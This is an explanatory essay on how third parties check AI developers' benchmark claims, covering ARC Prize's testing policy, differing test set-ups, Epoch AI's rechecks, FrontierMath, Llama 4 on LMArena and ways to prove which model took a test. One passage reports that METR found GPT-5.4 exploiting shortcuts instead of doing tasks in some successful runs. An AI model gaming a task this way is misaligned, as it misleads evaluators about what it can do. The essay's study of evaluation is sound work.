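The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes two ways an outside party can check a developer's claim. The outside party can confirm the developer's own test, by rerunning it or examining its method, or it can test the claim by other means. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop leading AI models. Its report is about safety claims, but the distinction applies equally well to claims of ability.

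| Check | Access it needs | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the developer's test | A near-identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules | Coding errors, biased scoring, a score that depends on small changes of wording | It repeats any flaw in the questions |
| Examine the method | Test plans, scoring rules and statistics, but not the model | Questions that measure something else, gaps in coverage | It misses errors that appear only when the test runs |
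| Run a new test | A representative model version and time to work with it | Abilities or faults that the developer's test missed | The evaluator's own test may be poor |
| Search for failures | The system as users will meet it, and preferably a list of known weaknesses | How badly the system can fail | A weak search finds nothing |

Rerunning a benchmark cannot expose leaked answers, just as more games against ordinary opponents would not have exposed KataGo's weakness.

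The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside parties usually rerun only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold. This saves money but makes the second score harder to interpret. A score chosen for being surprisingly high probably owes something to luck, so it will tend to be lower the second time even if nobody made a mistake.

Evaluators can also learn a lot by reading what the machine did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some successful runs the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, and without those runs the estimate fell to about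 6 hours.

### How ARC Prize checks a score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, writes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize checks a commercial model as follows:

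1. ARC Prize publishes some tasks and keeps others hidden. It tests commercial models on a hidden group that it calls semi-private. Very few people can see a second hidden group, which it uses for a competition.
2. The company that runs the model agrees not to retain any of the hidden tasks.
3. ARC Prize records the model's name, reasoning level and text limits in a public file. It leaves web search off, along with any other tools that the file does not mention.
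4. ARC Prize runs the test with its own public code, which sends each task to the company's computers. The model runs there and sends back its answers or moves.
5. ARC Prize scores a single run and does not average several.
6. It publishes the result within 30 days of completing the test, or of the model's release if that comes later. For the public tasks, it also publishes the model's outputs and the score on each task.

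ARC Prize runs the test, but the developer or another company runs the model, so the hidden tasks have to pass through that company's computers. ARC Prize calls these tasks "semi-private" because it acknowledges that some may leak over time. It replaces its benchmarks roughly once a year and tracks the gap between scores on the public and hidden tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap narrows, the hidden tasks may have leaked. This check fails when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, because there is hardly any gap to measure.

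Anyone can rerun the public tasks with the same code. For the hidden tasks, outsiders have to trust ARC Prize, and ARC Prize has to trust the company about which model produced the answers. A company that recognised ARC Prize's account could in principle route requests from that account to a stronger version of the model.

ARC Prize's policy is stricter for researchers outside the large companies who want a verified score. They have to publish their full solution and package it so that ARC Prize can swap in the hidden tasks and start the program with one click. ARC Prize reads the code before running it. It accepts the score only if the public and hidden results are within 3 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-2, or within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. This check is better than the one commercial models get because ARC Prize can see what it is running.

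ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000. However, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, lists twelve runs that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. The policy mentions these results but does not explain the exception. Exceeding the cap does not make the scores wrong, but outsiders can't hold a tester to rules that it sets aside without explanation.

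### Scores of 100% and 70.3% for the same model

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Between moves, the standard set-up keeps only the notes that the model writes down. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that they fit in its context window. In July, OpenAI argued for these features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official set-up. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores from both set-ups.

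| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude's 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table that omits the set-up. Claude presumably used the adapted set-up, since the table lists Gemini's score with that set-up.

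Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores can be correct because they measure different things. The score of 100% shows that the model can solve the hidden games when it has OpenAI's memory features, which any developer using it can switch on. One success is enough to support a claim about what a system can do. The score of 70.3% is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The ranking depends on the set-up, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard one and slightly behind it on the adapted one.

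A common interface may suit one company's models better than another's. The adapted scores have a similar problem, because a difference between two of them may come from the memory features rather than the models. The best solution is to report both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does.

Readers can still wrongly compare scores from different set-ups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted set-up, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's summary table lists 7.78% and 99.95% in one column, which makes the same mistake easy.

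GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was the best of six runs, one at each reasoning level. With the adapted set-up, the six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% and averaged 98.3%, so the choice of run makes little difference. With the standard set-up, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so readers need to know which reasoning level produced the headline score.

To compare the model with people, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, in the adapted set-up at its highest reasoning level. This is strong evidence that it learns these games at least as efficiently as ordinary people. Whether a verified score of this kind shows intelligence is still disputed. ARC Prize does not conclude that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules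 and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### How often checks agree with claims

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it chose the best model it had tested. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are evidence about reporting rather than about what AI can do now.

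| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the eight published scores differs from Epoch's by a statistically significant amount, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Seven of the published scores are on average about one point higher than Epoch's. The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from another evaluator, so it is little evidence of how developers report their own results.

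Epoch's statistical test could only have detected a fairly large exaggeration. With its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a difference had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. These errors also seem to come mostly from the limited number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, so a model that answers 73% of them correctly has a standard error of

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 198) ≈ 3.2 points,

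which is the figure Epoch gives for Claude Opus 4.1. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so this source of error largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Some of the small differences may therefore be real. They could come from a better prompt or from reporting a lucky run, and they are too small to mislead anyone much.

The comparison covers public questions with definite answers, so anyone with access to a model can rerun the test. Developers have good reason to be accurate when others can easily catch their errors. Most of the disputed cases involve tests that outsiders could not rerun, for example because the model was unreleased or the questions were hidden.

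### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, disclosed at the time that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

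In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the problems. This does not show that the first figure was false, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the benchmark had since grown from 180 problems to 290. The released o3 also scored lower than an earlier version on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark from ARC Prize. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's paper on that benchmark's successor, reports that a preview of o3 scored 76% in a cheaper configuration and 88% in one that cost an estimated $20,000 per task, while the released o3 scored 53% at medium reasoning effort. ARC Prize had verified the preview's scores, but OpenAI never released that system to the public.

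OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath solutions is a separate problem. Epoch held back the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's results on these with its results on the rest. If a model had learned the other answers, it should do worse on the held-back problems. However, this check is weak with so few of them. For a model that solves 25% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between 50 held-back problems and 240 others is

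√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/240)) ≈ 0.067,

or nearly 7 points. An advantage of 10 points from leaked answers could easily go unnoticed.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and o3's low score in April is evidence that it did not. But readers had to rely on an unwritten promise, which would have been unnecessary if Epoch had kept the solutions to itself. The dispute no longer matters for measuring ability, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

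### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a public ranking website where visitors type a question, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, but released a different version. The released version ranked around thirtieth when LMArena later added it.

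Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

LMArena had collected real votes and counted them correctly, so a recount would have confirmed Meta's ranking, but the name attached to the result was misleading. Outsiders discovered this because Meta had published the weights of the released version, and they could see that its replies differed from those on the website. Meta's published GPQA figure was roughly accurate, since Epoch's check of the released Maverick came within three points of it.

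### Two sets of graders for the same Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI recruited three former Olympiad medallists, who marked its solutions independently and had to agree on each score.

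The choice of graders mattered because both results scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, so losing one point would have turned either into silver. OpenAI's graders did not have the organisers' marking scheme, which is not public. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any competent mathematician could look for errors in them. Choosing one's own graders is therefore less worrying here than it would be for an essay, where there is no agreed way to settle whether a mark is fair.

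The organisers said they could not validate how the companies had produced the solutions, how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped. Official grading therefore established that the proofs deserved 35 points, but not that a model had written them unaided. Somebody independent would have had to watch or control the run to confirm that.

The contest organisers chose new problems and kept them secret until the students began, so neither company could have trained on them. The same problems could not be used for another such test, because they became public that week.

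### Who pays and who may publish

ARC Prize also takes money from the companies whose models it tests. It announced in November 2025 that five AI laboratories had become donors and their money would help build ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks and cannot delay a result. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a laboratory and stay out of decisions about it.

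These rules are sensible, but ARC Prize mostly enforces them itself. The 2025 announcement promised that a panel of academics would audit the testing process, but the current policy describes the panel's work as a high-level review that does not cover individual results. Nothing suggests that donations have affected a score, and ARC Prize published the less flattering figure for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched it.

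Payment is only one way for a developer to influence a check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when developers share non-public information with an evaluator, they can strongly influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published. The contracts are rarely public, so a reader who sees a favourable report may not know whether an unfavourable one exists.

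Developers could also choose among evaluators. Suppose five honest evaluators test a model, and their scores vary around its true score with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the highest of the five, that score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contract terms that prevent companies from choosing an auditor for its favourable results. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

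Early access can have a similar effect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained that enthusiasts saw GPT-6 Astra before its release and sceptics did not. He still called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which suggests that giving critics early access need not be disastrous for a developer.

Developers who publish their own scores can also change them. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 and found that five figures had changed after publication. These included scores for a rival, Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% on FrontierMath and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and an outside expert told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. Both explanations are plausible, but readers would have had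 less to guess about if an independent body had run the evaluations and kept a public record of its runs.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to limit what they share with outsiders. A model's weights and training data are valuable, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying to develop it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them, and that evaluators sometimes want a version with fewer safeguards, which would be dangerous if misused. Rerunning tests also takes staff time and computing power.

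Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential, but say that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers under strict terms. Similar terms seem workable for most of what an evaluator needs. A company can reasonably ask an evaluator not to describe how its model works, but that does not justify letting the company decide whether a poor score is published.

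### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals for better checks appeared in 2026. They mostly concern different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | Main demand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January | Independent auditors with deep access to a company's systems and records | How to reach the highest levels of assurance |
| OpenAI, May | Reports that state the claim, the set-up, the budget and checks for misleading scores | Who pays and who controls publication |
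| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July | Objectives and methods fixed before the test | How to interpret the results |
| Outside runs of all launch benchmarks | No published score from the developer's own run | Who would pay, and how to prove that the tested model is the released one |

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of safety and security, and the same scale would suit claims of intelligence. At the lowest level, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the system changes. Under that rule, the verified scores of the o3 preview would not have carried over to the released model.

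OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators match the set-up to the claim. They should use the strongest credible set-up for a claim about the most a system can do, and keep conditions the same for a comparison. The playbook cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

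This is good advice, and it also suits OpenAI, whose models benefit greatly from a richer set-up. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to include at least one run with Codex, its coding agent. Evaluators have reason to agree, since many customers use the models with Codex. But evaluators should choose the other set-ups themselves, because a developer that designs every set-up partly controls the result.

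The International Network tells the people who run the tests to define in advance what they want to measure and what they are leaving out, and to record every change to a prompt or scoring rule, with its effect on the score. If a computer program does the grading, it also tells them to compare the program's grades with human ones on a representative sample. That comparison would probably have exposed the faulty grading behind GPT-4's perfect score at MIT.

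Some people in the field want an outside body, instead of developers, to run all benchmarks. A company would send its model to that body before launch, and the body would publish the scores. They argue mainly that developers' methods differ too much for readers to compare the results. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, but OpenAI for some time reported scores on 477 of them, and Anthropic once used 489. A model that solved 382 tasks would score 80% out of 477 but 76% out of 500.

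Car makers accept a similar arrangement. Euro NCAP has published independent crash ratings since 1997, and manufacturers advertise the good ones. A crash tester can buy the car from a dealer, but a benchmark tester working before launch has to accept whatever model the company supplies. Outside runs would make scores comparable and harder to report selectively, but they would not have prevented the confusion over Llama 4 unless someone had repeated the test on the released version. They would also give a lot of power to whoever chose the standard set-up, so the outside body should publish a second score using the developer's preferred set-up.

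### Proving which model took the test

Computer scientists have several ways to show which model produced an answer without handing over the model. A developer can begin by publishing a hash of the model's weights, which is a short string of characters computed from the weights file. Changing a single number in the file gives a different string, so the developer cannot later replace the file and claim that it is the original. The hash does not show that this file produced the answers in a test, so the developer also needs a way to link the two.

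A zero-knowledge proof can link each answer to the model with the published hash. The developer's computer produces the proof along with the answer, and the evaluator can check it without learning anything else about the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger.

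Random checks would reduce the cost. The developer could commit itself to all its answers, and the evaluator could then choose some of them at random and ask for proofs. If the developer had used another model for a share q of the answers, k checks would expose it with a probability of

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If 5% of the answers would fail a check, checking 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The developer must commit itself before learning which answers the evaluator will check, for the same reason that interrogators should keep their questions secret.

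Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors can sign a statement of which program and weights they loaded, while hiding the contents from everyone else. An evaluator could load secret questions into the same processor, so that neither side saw the other's material. ARC Prize would then no longer have to reveal its hidden tasks to the developer. However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into such hardware.

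Testers without special access can compare samples of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for companies that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the 31 services they tested, the replies differed statistically from those produced by Meta's published weights. The method requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. If the weights are secret, testers can detect that the replies have changed since an earlier test, but they can't tell which version the developer originally used.

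None of these methods shows what a model learned in training, so they cannot rule out leaked questions. They can show that customers will get the tested model only if the developer also uses them on its public service. Brundage and colleagues consider their two highest levels of assurance not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Evaluators of the leading commercial models still have to trust the developer about which model they are testing.

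### A wager with agreed rules

Many disputes over a claimed pass begin because the claimant set the rules alone. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the two avoided this problem by agreeing on the rules beforehand. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

Their published rules create a committee of three, with Kurzweil or his delegate, Kapor or his delegate, and a third member whom both accept. The committee chooses three interrogators and three human witnesses. Each interrogator talks by text with the three people and the machine, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The machine has to meet two conditions:

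- At least two of the three interrogators judge it to be human.
- When the interrogators rank the four witnesses by how human they seem, the machine's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Both men helped to write the rules, so neither can easily blame them afterwards. The rules also address two of the main complaints about the Reading event, that each conversation was short and that the organisers alone picked the interrogators. An interrogator with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the witness something new or try many different kinds of question.

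The weakness is the number of interrogators. If each had an 80% chance of recognising the machine, at least two of the three would still take it for a human about 10% of the time, since

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

The ranking would rule out some of these lucky passes, but it can also fail a machine that nobody can tell from a person. Such a machine is one of four equally convincing witnesses, so it would meet the ranking condition at least half the time but could miss it by chance. One successful test is enough for Kurzweil to win, so the chance of a lucky pass also grows with the number of attempts.

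The protocol works well for a wager because it produces a definite winner. It would be a better measurement with 30 interrogators chosen in the same way and a rule that every attempt counts. Believers and sceptics could agree on such a protocol for any benchmark, including who keeps the questions and which set-up the machine may use.

### What a checkable claim has to state

These cases suggest a short list of what a claimant should put in writing:

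- **The exact model version, and whether the public can use it.** Meta entered one version of Llama 4 in a ranking and released another.
- **The test set-up.** GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one and 70.3% with another.
- **Every run, and the rule for choosing the headline score.** GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% was the best of six.
- **Who has seen the questions and answers.** OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's solutions.
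- **Who graded the answers, and by what scheme.** One lost point would have cost either company its gold at the Olympiad.
- **Who paid, and who could stop publication.** ARC Prize takes donations from laboratories but does not let them delay a result.
- **The pass criterion, with the date on which the claimant fixed it.** Kurzweil and Kapor settled theirs decades before the deadline.
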